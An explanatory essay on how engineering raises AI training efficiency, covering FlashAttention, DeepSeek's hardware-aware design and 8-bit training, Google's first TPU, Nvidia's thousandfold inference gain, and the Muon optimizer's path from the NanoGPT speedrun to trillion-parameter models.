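Python is slow here because it interprets every instruction as it runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Reordering the loops leaves the arithmetic the same but makes better use of memory, which delivers numbers in blocks of neighbours. The original order used one number from each block before jumping 4,096 places ahead, while the better order uses the whole block.

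*Tiling* means calculating the answer in small squares. One row of the answer has 4,096 entries, and calculating it takes about 16.8 million memory accesses, because the program reads the entire second table. A square of 64 by 64 also has 4,096 entries but takes only 528,384 accesses, because the program uses each number it fetches to calculate 64 entries.

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) took a similar example further in *There's plenty of room at the Top*. They added instructions that process several numbers at once, and their final program ran more than 60,000 times faster than plain Python.

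No frontier laboratory could save that much, because its researchers already multiply matrices with libraries that specialists have tuned, not in plain Python. A programmer can usually save the most when a calculation or a chip is new, because earlier programmers have done the least to optimize it.

### AlexNet

In 2012, when training large neural networks on GPUs was still fairly new, Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, wrote code that made a much larger experiment practical. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that Yann LeCun and others had been developing since the late 1980s. Such a network slides small filters across an image and uses the same filter values at every position, so a good GPU kernel, like those Krizhevsky wrote, can do many operations for each byte it fetches.

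The network had about 60 million parameters, and Krizhevsky trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. He used two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network didn't fit on one card, so he put half of it on each and had the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the results of several networks, and a single network missed about 18 per cent.

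If the code had run at a tenth of the speed, each training run would have taken nearly two months, and designing a network takes many runs. But others could also write such code. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already trained convolutional networks on GPUs and won image-recognition contests with them in 2011. The achievement also took more than code. Hinton, Krizhevsky's supervisor, has said that Sutskever thought they should do it and Krizhevsky made it work. Without them, somebody else would probably have done it within a few years, as Sutskever guessed.

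### FlashAttention

The best-known kernel of the language-model era is FlashAttention, which calculates attention. Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so a text of N tokens produces a table of N × N scores. With 32,768 tokens, the table has about a billion entries and fills 2 gigabytes, and a model calculates many such tables. A standard kernel writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights, and reads the weights back to average the values.

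Many researchers had tried to speed this up with approximations that needed less arithmetic. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *FlashAttention* that many of these methods were no faster in practice because they ignored memory traffic. Their kernel gives the exact answer and never writes the big table to main memory. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into the chip's fast memory, calculates the scores there, adds their contribution to a running result and discards them.

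The difficulty is softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The kernel doesn't know that sum until it has seen every block. Programs also subtract the largest score first, so that the exponentials don't become too big to store, and the kernel doesn't know the largest score either. It therefore keeps three running figures for each token: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted sum of values so far (o). When a new block arrives with scores s and values v, it updates them:

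new m = the larger of m and the highest s in the block

new ℓ = e^(m − new m) × ℓ + sum of e^(s − new m)

new o = e^(m − new m) × o + sum of e^(s − new m) × v

After the last block, the answer is o ÷ ℓ. The factor e^(m − new m) corrects the earlier totals whenever a larger score appears.

Suppose the first block holds one token with score 0 and value 10, so m = 0, ℓ = 1 and o = 10. The second holds one token with score 1.1 and value 20. The correction factor is e^(−1.1), or about 1/3, so ℓ becomes 1/3 + 1 and o becomes 10/3 + 20. Dividing o by ℓ gives 17.5. Ordinary softmax gives the two tokens weights of 1/4 and 3/4, which produce the same answer.

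During training, the kernel also recalculates the scores when it works out the corrections to the parameters, which is quicker than fetching stored ones. In one test on an A100, the GPU that Nvidia sold before the H100, the kernel did 13 per cent more arithmetic than the standard one but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

The saving on a whole model was smaller and depended on the code used for comparison. Training the smallest GPT-2 took 2.7 days with Dao and colleagues' code, compared with 9.5 days with the widely used Hugging Face code and 4.7 with Nvidia's Megatron-LM. For BERT-large, an older language model, they compared their code with the code Nvidia had used to set a speed record, and training time fell only from 20.0 minutes to 17.4.

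FlashAttention also made longer texts practical, because its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of the length. With it, GPT-2 could process four times as much text at once and still train 30 per cent faster than Megatron-LM's implementation did with the shorter texts.

### Four versions for three chips

| Version | Year | Authors | Chip | Speedup for attention | Utilisation |
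|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2022 | 5 | A100 | 2 to 4 times over earlier kernels | 25–40% |
| 2 | 2023 | 1 | A100 | About 2 times over version 1 | 50–73% |
| 3 | 2024 | 6 | H100 | 1.5 to 2 times over version 2 | Up to 75% |
| 4 | 2026 | 6 | B200 | 1.1 to 1.3 times over Nvidia's own library | Up to 71% |

Tri Dao wrote the second version, *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), alone. The A100 does matrix multiplication 16 times as fast as other arithmetic, so Dao removed as much of the other arithmetic as possible, for example by dividing by ℓ once at the end instead of after every block. Dao also split each long text among more of the chip's processors, some of which had been idle.

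On the H100, this version reached only 35 per cent utilisation. The chip could multiply matrices, calculate exponentials and move data at the same time, but the program was not designed to do so. Attention requires relatively few exponentials, but the H100 can calculate only 3.9 trillion a second, so in a typical attention calculation they take half as long as the matrix multiplications. Shah and colleagues designed the third version so that one block's exponentials run during another block's multiplications. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 trillion operations a second to between 620 and 640 trillion. With other changes, the best speed reached 740 trillion.

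The B200 then doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of exponentials, so the two now take equally long. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) moved 10 to 25 per cent of the exponentials to other circuits, which approximate them with a polynomial. They also skipped the correction step unless the largest score had risen enough to matter. Their version reached 1,613 trillion operations a second.

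Multiplying the speedups in the table together would be wrong, because they compare different kernels on different chips. Much of the third version's gain came from recovering utilisation that the second had lost in the move to the H100, and the third doesn't run on the B200 at all. Kernel programmers have to do similar work again for every new generation of chips.

The number of authors did not grow steadily. Dao is an author of all four papers, and Jay Shah and Vijay Thakkar of the last two. This overlap suggests that few people can do such work at the highest level, though it doesn't show that nobody else would have done it. The first version started from code by Nvidia engineers, and the first paper describes tiling and recalculation as established techniques. In 2021, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats had already published another way to avoid storing the whole table. Nvidia has since built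 many of the fourth version's techniques into its own library, which now performs about as well.

Dao and colleagues also gave the code away. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that the major training and inference frameworks include FlashAttention. A company doesn't need to employ Dao to benefit, so FlashAttention probably saved the field far more than it saved any one laboratory. A secret kernel would give its owner a bigger advantage over rivals.

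Engineers are still finding improvements. Stashuk and Yu, both at Meta, rewrote the fourth version with Shah and measured an average gain of 7.3 per cent across 24 test cases (*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, 2026). They did this mainly by fixing in advance the number that softmax subtracts, which removes the correction step, and by using an approximation of the exponential that needs less computation. The gain was 11.7 per cent when each token's attention covered all the others, but only 3.1 per cent when it covered only earlier ones, as in most language models. The new kernel was also less precise, with a worst-case relative error in one set of gradients about six times that of the fourth version.

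### Two limits on the saving

Utilisation cannot pass 100 per cent, so a kernel that already reaches 75 per cent can become at most a third faster on the same chip. Stashuk and colleagues profiled one kernel with even less room to improve. Its matrix circuits were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all the remaining idle time would have made it only about 3.7 per cent faster. Once a kernel is perfect, any further gain requires a change to the chip or the calculation. A better model design does not have this limit, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing with compute.

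The other limit is that speeding up one part of a program helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a part takes a share p of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole program becomes faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

If attention takes 30 per cent of the time and becomes three times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or 1.25. Even if attention took no time at all, the speedup would be only 1.43. This is why a kernel that made attention several times faster could cut BERT's training time by just 13 per cent. FlashAttention helps more with long texts because the computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length, so attention takes up a larger share of the total time.

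When attention takes 30 per cent of a run's time, the 3.1 per cent gain for language models makes the whole run about 0.9 per cent faster. If all of OpenAI's estimated $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 had gone on runs like this one, that speedup would have saved about $45 million, and the 1.25-fold gain would have saved $1 billion. Real savings would be lower, since many experiments spend their time on other things, but they could easily exceed a programmer's pay.

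Programmers can get more speed from a chip by using less precise numbers, but the lost precision can spoil the results. Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, tried this alone, starting from another group's code. When a finished model was producing answers, attention ran up to 2.13 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. In training, a version that mixed 4-bit and 8-bit numbers sped up a complete step for a model with 8 billion parameters by at most 14%. When Hu also used 4-bit numbers for the attention weights and values, every test run failed to converge.

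## When does efficiency work need a whole organisation?

FlashAttention gives the same results as the kernels it replaces, so a programmer can improve it without asking anyone to change the model. Many other savings affect several parts of the system at once, so the people who design the model and the people who write its kernels have to agree on them. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, depended heavily on such savings.

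### How DeepSeek fitted a model to its chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia made the H800 for China to comply with American export controls. It multiplies matrices as fast as the H100 but has slower connections to other chips.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion for each token. Nearly every layer contains 256 small networks, the experts, and sends each token to eight of them. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the data for each token had to travel to the right GPUs and back. Communication took about as long as calculation, so the chips would have been idle about half the time if they had done one after the other.

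DeepSeek solved part of the problem by changing the model. Connections between servers carried 50 gigabytes a second and those inside a server carried 160, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token's data crossed the slower connection once per server, and the faster connections inside the server then carried it to the experts there.

DeepSeek also wrote a new schedule, DualPipe. It paired a forward pass (the prediction step) on one piece of text with a backward pass (the correction step) on another, so a GPU could calculate for one while it sent data for the other. It also shortened the time GPUs spent waiting for work from earlier layers. If a forward pass takes one unit of time, a backward pass takes two and communication takes none, DeepSeek's formulas give 45 units of waiting for a standard schedule, 15 for a more recent one and 14 for DualPipe. DualPipe's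 main advantage over the more recent schedule was therefore that GPUs could calculate while they sent data. DualPipe fed text in from both ends of the model, which meant keeping two copies of the parameters. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), later work showed that this was unnecessary.

Sending data between GPUs while they calculate takes up some of their processors. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processors on each GPU for communication, equivalent to giving up about 310 whole GPUs across the cluster. Its programmers wrote parts of the communication kernels in PTX, a low-level Nvidia instruction language that most kernel programmers never need to use. As a result, the kernels used less of the memory that all the processors on a GPU share, and interfered less with the calculations.

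### Training with 8-bit numbers

An H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but eight bits can represent at most 256 values. Programs usually multiply a whole table of numbers by one scaling factor so that the largest fits. A single very large number can then cause many small ones to round to zero. DeepSeek instead used a separate factor for each group of 128 signals passed between layers and for each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

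Another problem was that the chip's matrix circuits keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they add up the products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's kernel therefore moved the total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. Since the scaling groups also had 128 numbers, the kernel could apply the scaling factors at the same time.

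DeepSeek left the most sensitive operations, including attention, at higher precision. It then trained two test models in both 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and for each model the two versions' errors stayed within 0.25 per cent of each other. When DeepSeek tried a simpler scheme, which used 128-by-128 blocks for the gradients of the signals too, the training of a 16-billion-parameter model failed. These tests took a lot of compute. The larger test model had about 230 billion parameters and learned from about 0.9 trillion tokens. If it used as many parameters per token as the similar DeepSeek-V2 (21 billion), training both versions took about 7 per cent as much compute as V3's pre-training.

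The savings also depended on one another. Without the limit of four servers, there might have been too much communication to hide. Using 8-bit numbers halved the data that GPUs sent to the experts and saved memory. This and other memory savings let DeepSeek avoid splitting individual matrix multiplications between GPUs, which would have added communication. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek said it had aligned each design decision with the limits of its hardware. A kernel programmer working alone could not have done this, because several of the decisions changed the model.

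Most of V3's saving came from the model design, as a comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B helps show. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama, about 11.6 times as many as V3's pre-training. By the usual formula, Llama also needed about 11.5 times as much compute, because each token used all 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek's chips therefore did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as Meta's. DeepSeek's engineering kept slow connections from cancelling the saving from the design.

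### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours over about 54 days. Adapting the model to longer texts and post-training brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives the widely quoted cost of $5.576 million.

The report states that this figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. The figure also leaves out salaries, and it is based on an assumed rental price for the chips, not what DeepSeek paid for them. If final training runs took about the same share of R&D compute spending at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute in total.

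The report credits about 150 people with research and engineering, 31 with data annotation and 18 with business and compliance. Each group is listed alphabetically, so the founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears in the middle of the engineers.

In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, Liang said the company had no mysterious geniuses. It mostly hired new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years into their careers. Staff could use the training cluster without asking permission, and managers assigned more people to an idea once it looked promising. For example, one young researcher thought of a way to compress the keys and values that a model keeps in memory for every earlier token, and a team then spent months making it work. In V3, the method stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for ordinary attention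 with the same dimensions.

### What DeepSeek-V4 added

In April 2026 DeepSeek released previews of two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on them, is mostly about processing very long texts efficiently.

In a text of a million tokens, some layers merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, leaving 250,000 entries. For each new token, these layers in V4-Pro then use only the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant. Other layers merge every 128 tokens, leaving about 7,800 entries, and use them all. Both types of layer also use the last 128 tokens uncompressed, to preserve nearby detail. DeepSeek estimated that at this length V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much calculation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much memory for keys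 and values. On short texts V4-Pro probably needs more calculation than V3.2, which used only 37 billion parameters per token.

DeepSeek also wrote a kernel that divides the experts into small groups. While a GPU calculates for one group, it fetches data for the next and returns the results of the previous one. The kernel was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as good kernels that do these jobs separately in ordinary use, and up to 1.96 times as fast when quick responses mattered most. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

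The report also explains when a GPU can hide all its communication. If h is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and d is the width of an expert, sending one token to one expert takes 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes. The chip can hide the communication if

speed of calculation ÷ speed of connection ≤ 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

In V4-Pro, the expert width d is 3,072, so each gigabyte per second of connection speed supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second. Halving that width would double the connection speed the chips need, so a company can't sensibly choose its model and its network separately.

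V4 also used the Muon optimizer for most of its parameters and stored its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. The smaller numbers save memory, but current chips multiply them by 8-bit signals no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek wrote that future chips could be a third more efficient at this, but it depends on chip design companies for that improvement.

### Google's first TPU

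Google was able to design its own chip. In 2013 it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres' computing capacity. It therefore started work on a chip for *inference* (running a finished model), and aimed for ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money. Jouppi, Young and colleagues report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that Google designed, built and installed this chip, the first TPU, in 15 months.

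The central idea was fairly simple. In an ordinary processor, multiplying matrices takes much less energy than fetching the numbers and controlling the work. The TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 small multipliers, and numbers pass from one multiplier to the next. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, said that this let the chip use each number more than 100 times per fetch and cut the extra energy per calculation more than tenfold. Each multiplier does a multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle, so the top speed is

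65,536 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

Jouppi and colleagues tested six programs that represented 95 per cent of Google's demand for neural network inference. Weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 29 times as fast as an Intel server processor and 15 times as fast as one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 card. A server with TPUs did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as one with K80s.

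The paper has 76 authors, which gives a rough idea of how many people were involved. Norm Jouppi, the technical lead, told Google Cloud that Google was still hiring the team while building the chip, and that it shipped the first version without corrections. The deadline limited the design, though. The team estimated that the K80's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed, but they had no time to add it. The TPU also lacked many energy-saving features, and in one test it used 88 per cent of its full power when it was 10 per cent busy.

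A few architects could have chosen the grid design, especially since researchers had proposed such designs in the 1970s. But Google also had to write a compiler and drivers, and it needed enough computing work to justify making the chip. Google Cloud says the company expected to build fewer than 10,000 of the chips but built more than 100,000.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, divided a decade of improvement in single-chip inference into four factors that multiply to a 1,000-fold gain.

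| Source of gain | Factor | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | Chip architects, then programmers and model developers |
| More powerful instructions | 12.5 | Chip architects, then programmers |
| Newer manufacturing processes | 2.5 | Manufacturers and their equipment suppliers |
| Sparsity | 2 | Chip architects, then model developers |

The circuitry for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so going from 32 bits to 8 can shrink it by about a factor of 16. Chips such as the TPU use more powerful instructions that each start many multiplications at once, which reduces the energy used for control. Chips can also exploit sparsity by skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's version doubles the speed only if a developer has set two of every four parameters to zero without ruining the model.

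A small group of architects could decide on everything except the manufacturing process. Their choices account for a factor of 400, or 87 per cent of the total gain when counted in doublings. But this breakdown probably understates how much manufacturing mattered. Nvidia's leading chip went from about 7 billion transistors to 80 billion over the decade, and architects could not have added so many arithmetic circuits without the extra transistors. The thousandfold figure also compares top speeds, and DeepSeek's 8-bit training shows how much work it can take to use a new number format without spoiling the results.

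Newer gains come from whole systems as well as single chips. NVIDIA says its GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs, runs V4-Pro with 30 times the performance per watt of its older H200 at similar response speeds. A small group of architects could not build such a rack without manufacturers, network engineers and cooling specialists.

### Can good engineers make up for missing chips?

About 150 researchers and engineers produced DeepSeek's V3, a model comparable to leading ones, with a fairly small cluster. This is weaker evidence than people often suggest when they cite DeepSeek as proof that a few elite engineers can offset a shortage of chips. V4 shows that efficiency helps with some abilities more than others. V4-Pro's pre-training took about four times as much compute as V4-Flash's. With their longest reasoning, V4-Flash scored 94.8 per cent on a mathematics competition and V4-Pro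 scored 95.2, so the extra compute barely mattered there. On a test of factual recall, V4-Flash scored 34.1 and V4-Pro scored 57.9, so DeepSeek's methods did not replace compute for remembering facts. V4-Pro beat the OpenAI and Anthropic models that DeepSeek tested on recall but trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 75.6.

DeepSeek's staff have said that compute limits them. Their December 2025 report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports that founder Liang Wenfeng told investors the gap with the United States was mainly one of resources, not talent, and that DeepSeek's compute could support only models of around ten billion parameters. He presumably meant the parameters used for each token, since V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion in total.

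Outside observers mostly agree. DeepSeek estimated that V4's reasoning was three to six months behind the best models, but ChinaTalk, in *DeepSeek V4*, thought the gap felt larger. ChinaTalk also quotes Chinese reporting that the move from Nvidia to Huawei chips helped delay the model. According to the same reporting, DeepSeek postponed training it to generate images and video mainly because the company lacked computing power and cash. Before the release, Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research had warned in Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI* that such a move would need "substantial re-engineering". That work takes scarce engineers away from improving the model. According to Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Chinese chips run finished models well but still struggle with training.

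It is also unclear how severe DeepSeek's shortage was. Daily Sabah mentions reports, which Nvidia called far-fetched, that DeepSeek trained V4 on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the reports are true, V4 is weaker evidence of what engineers can do without good hardware.

Efficiency also helps companies with more chips. Halving the compute needed for training is like adding 2,048 GPUs for a company that has 2,048, and like adding 100,000 for a company that has 100,000. Richer rivals can use the many methods that DeepSeek publishes, and they can hire its engineers. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek lost core staff to companies including Tencent and ByteDance, and that it sought outside investment in April 2026 partly to train larger models and partly to keep and recruit talented people.

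## How does one person's idea reach a frontier model?

DeepSeek trained most of V4's parameters with Muon, an optimizer that came from a public contest rather than a large laboratory. The machine-learning researcher Keller Jordan introduced it in that contest in October 2024, on a 124-million-parameter model. Nine months later, Moonshot released a trillion-parameter model it had trained with a modified version of Muon. Most of the steps in between are public, so it is unusually easy to see who did what.

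### A race to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest that started from code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. His code trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Entrants try to reach the same error on unseen web pages, 3.28, in less time on the same hardware. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), a copy of the contest's rules and records, entrants may change the network, the optimizer and almost everything else, but not the stream of training text. They must also repeat the run enough times to show that they didn't reach the target by luck.

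| Date | Record in minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's code |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Better step size and encoding of word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 | Improvements to Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Changes to the network |
| 18 October 2024 | 13.1 | Muon's work divided among the GPUs |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.9 | The last of 15 further records |

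The three Muon records together made training about 1.6 times as fast. Training became about 15 times as fast overall during this period, so Muon contributed roughly 18 per cent of the gain, measured in doublings. Dozens of smaller changes contributed the rest, and people have kept finding more. Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* reports a record of 1.23 minutes by August 2026.

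The training run that introduced Muon cost about $7 at $2 per GPU-hour, so an individual could afford to test many versions of an idea.

### What the optimizer does

Most of a network's parameters sit in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of signals into another. Optimizers usually keep a running total of recent gradients, the momentum, which for each matrix is another matrix of the same shape. AdamW, the standard optimizer, ignores this arrangement and adjusts every number separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole:

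new M = μ × M + G

new W = W − η × O

W is the matrix of parameters, G is its gradient, M is the momentum, and μ is a constant, such as 0.95, that gradually reduces the influence of old gradients. A matrix's *singular values* are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. O is a version of M whose singular values are roughly equal.

Suppose the momentum matrix has the rows (3.1, 1.7) and (1.7, 3.1). It turns the input (1, 1) into (4.8, 4.8), and (1, −1) into (1.4, −1.4), so its singular values are 4.8 and 1.4. If the optimizer used this matrix directly, one step would change the network's response to the first input 3.4 times as much as its response to the second. Jordan found that in real transformers a few directions dominate the momentum matrix far more than this, and he suspected that the weaker directions matter for learning.

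Calculating the singular values exactly is too slow. Muon uses a procedure called the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries (5 in this example), so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then repeats a step such as

new X = 2X − 1.5(XXᵀ)X + 0.5(XXᵀ)²X

This turns each singular value s into 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged.

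| Steps | Singular values | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 and 0.28 | 0.62, 0.34 | 0.34, 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.00 and 0.53 | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.00 and 0.86 | 0.93, 0.07 | 0.07, 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |

The final matrix changes the response to both inputs equally. Jordan replaced the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5 with 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. Five steps with the new coefficients multiply a very small singular value by up to about 485, instead of 32. The singular values end up between about 0.7 and 1.1 and never settle at 1, but this doesn't seem to make training worse.

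Muon's extra arithmetic is easy to estimate. One Newton-Schulz step on a matrix with n rows and n columns takes about 6n³ operations, and training takes about 6n² for each token. If the program processes B tokens before each update, five steps therefore add

5n ÷ B

In the speedrun, with n = 768 and B = 524,288, that is 0.7 per cent.

Researchers still disagree about why Muon works. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) report in *Muon is Not That Special* that random or inverted singular values work just as well as equal ones. If they are right, Jordan found a good method for a reason that was at least partly wrong.

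### Older mathematics and a public test

Very little of the mathematics was new. Günther Schulz published an iteration of this type in 1933 to invert matrices. In 2015 David Carlson and colleagues trained networks with equalised singular values, but they used a slower calculation and no momentum. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues added momentum in 2022, and found that a well-tuned ordinary optimizer beat their method. In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that a simplified form of Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, also equalises singular values. They suggested Newton-Schulz for the calculation, and Bernstein sent Jordan their draft.

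Jordan worked out a fast version through trial and error, partly in an earlier image recognition contest. Vlado Boza found that Muon works better when it handles the query, key and value matrices separately. Yuchen Jin tested it on larger models and paid for most of the GPU time. Jordan then described Muon in a blog post rather than a formal paper, and listed seven authors.

Jordan argued that the speedrun was better evidence than a paper, because researchers who propose a new optimizer often compare it with a badly tuned AdamW. In the speedrun, anyone who knew how to tune AdamW better could have switched back to it and taken the record, especially since AdamW needs less time per step. Seven different people set the next 12 records, and none of them switched back. This was strong evidence for small models, but Jordan acknowledged not knowing whether Muon would work on large models, on big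 clusters or for fine-tuning.

### What it took to reach a trillion parameters

Muon's advantage shrank when Moonshot tried it on larger models and more text. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report that some parameters kept growing until 16-bit numbers could no longer represent them precisely. The team added *weight decay*, a standard part of AdamW that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original Muon learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay finished ahead of both the original and AdamW.

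They also corrected the size of the updates. When the singular values are all 1, the typical entry of O gets smaller as the matrix gets larger. It is 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71, in the two-by-two example, but 1 ÷ √4,096, or 0.016, in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Large matrices were therefore learning too slowly. Moonshot's rule for a matrix with A rows and B columns is

new W = W − η × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λ × W)

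where λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The typical entry is now 0.2 for every shape, close to what AdamW produces, so engineers can reuse the settings they have already tuned for AdamW.

Moonshot then had to split the work across a cluster of GPUs. With AdamW, each GPU can update its own share of the parameters independently, but Newton-Schulz needs the whole matrix. In Moonshot's version, each GPU collects the missing pieces, calculates the full update and keeps only its own part. This sends up to 25 per cent more data than AdamW, though Muon stores one running total per parameter and AdamW stores two. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable slowdown when they used it to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Dion* (2025), a paper on a rival method, objected that this makes many GPUs repeat the same calculation, so at the size of Llama 3.1 405B the overhead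 would exceed the 0.5 per cent that the formula above predicts.

Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model, needed one more fix. With Muon, the scores that attention calculates from queries and keys sometimes grew out of control. After each update, Moonshot's engineers checked the largest score in each attention calculation, and if it exceeded a limit, they multiplied the matrices that produce queries and keys by

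√(limit ÷ largest score)

If the limit is 100 and the largest score is 400, both matrices shrink by half and the score falls to 100. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's report, says the model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) adds that the scores later settled on their own and the clipping no longer took effect.

Other companies adapted the method further. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5 as another model trained with Muon. According to the *DeepSeek-V4* report, DeepSeek kept Moonshot's weight decay and rescaling but dropped the clipping, because its model already normalises queries and keys. DeepSeek also used ten Newton-Schulz steps, eight with Jordan's coefficients and two with the gentler ones from the example, which bring the singular values very close to 1.

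Magakyan and colleagues explain why five steps may be too few for a model of that size. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the normalised singular values get smaller as models grow, in some late layers almost in proportion to the number of parameters. At frontier scale, five steps would leave many of these values well short of 1. Mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute in New York addressed the same problem by working out the best coefficients for each step, and the leading speedrun entries now use their method.

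PyTorch, the programming library that many AI researchers use, now includes Muon. Programmers can choose between three rules for the size of its updates, one each from Jordan, Moonshot and Bernstein.

### How much compute does Muon save?

Moonshot's tests gave the most favourable result. Liu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's compute to reach the same error, a 1.9-fold gain in efficiency. They searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon, so poor tuning of AdamW probably doesn't explain the gain. The advantage may shrink with scale. Their fitted curves have exponents of 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW, which would cut the gain by about 8 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute, but a difference this small could be noise.

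Other researchers found smaller gains. Essential AI reported in 2025 that Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens, a gain of less than 1.2 times. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a comparison on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, found that Muon and similar optimizers could be 30 to 40 per cent faster than a well-tuned AdamW, measured in training steps. Muon did best when models trained on the usual amount of text for their size, but SOAP, another descendant of Shampoo, did better when they trained on eight times as much.

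Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, show how much a comparison of the Muon and AdamW optimizers depends on tuning and on what researchers measure. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer on two small language models and two image models. On the language models, Muon's average error over the whole run was 3 to 4 per cent lower than AdamW's when both were trained on the same amount of data. But a randomly chosen AdamW setting did 7.5 per cent worse than the best one, on average across the four tasks. Careless tuning of AdamW could therefore create an apparent advantage for Muon about twice as large as the real one. Careless tuning could also hide a real advantage, since a random Muon setting did 13.7 per cent worse than Muon's best.

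With equal training time, the ranking on language reversed, and AdamW's average error was 3 to 7 per cent lower. Muon's updates took up more than half of the training time, partly because the program processed only 4,096 tokens before each one. By the formula above, with n = 384, Muon increases the arithmetic in the layers it trains by as much as 47 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent in the speedrun. Akhtar and colleagues also used a basic version of Muon on a single GPU, and they warn against applying their timings to large models. Their result shows that Muon can waste time in small experiments, but it doesn't show that Moonshot made a mistake.

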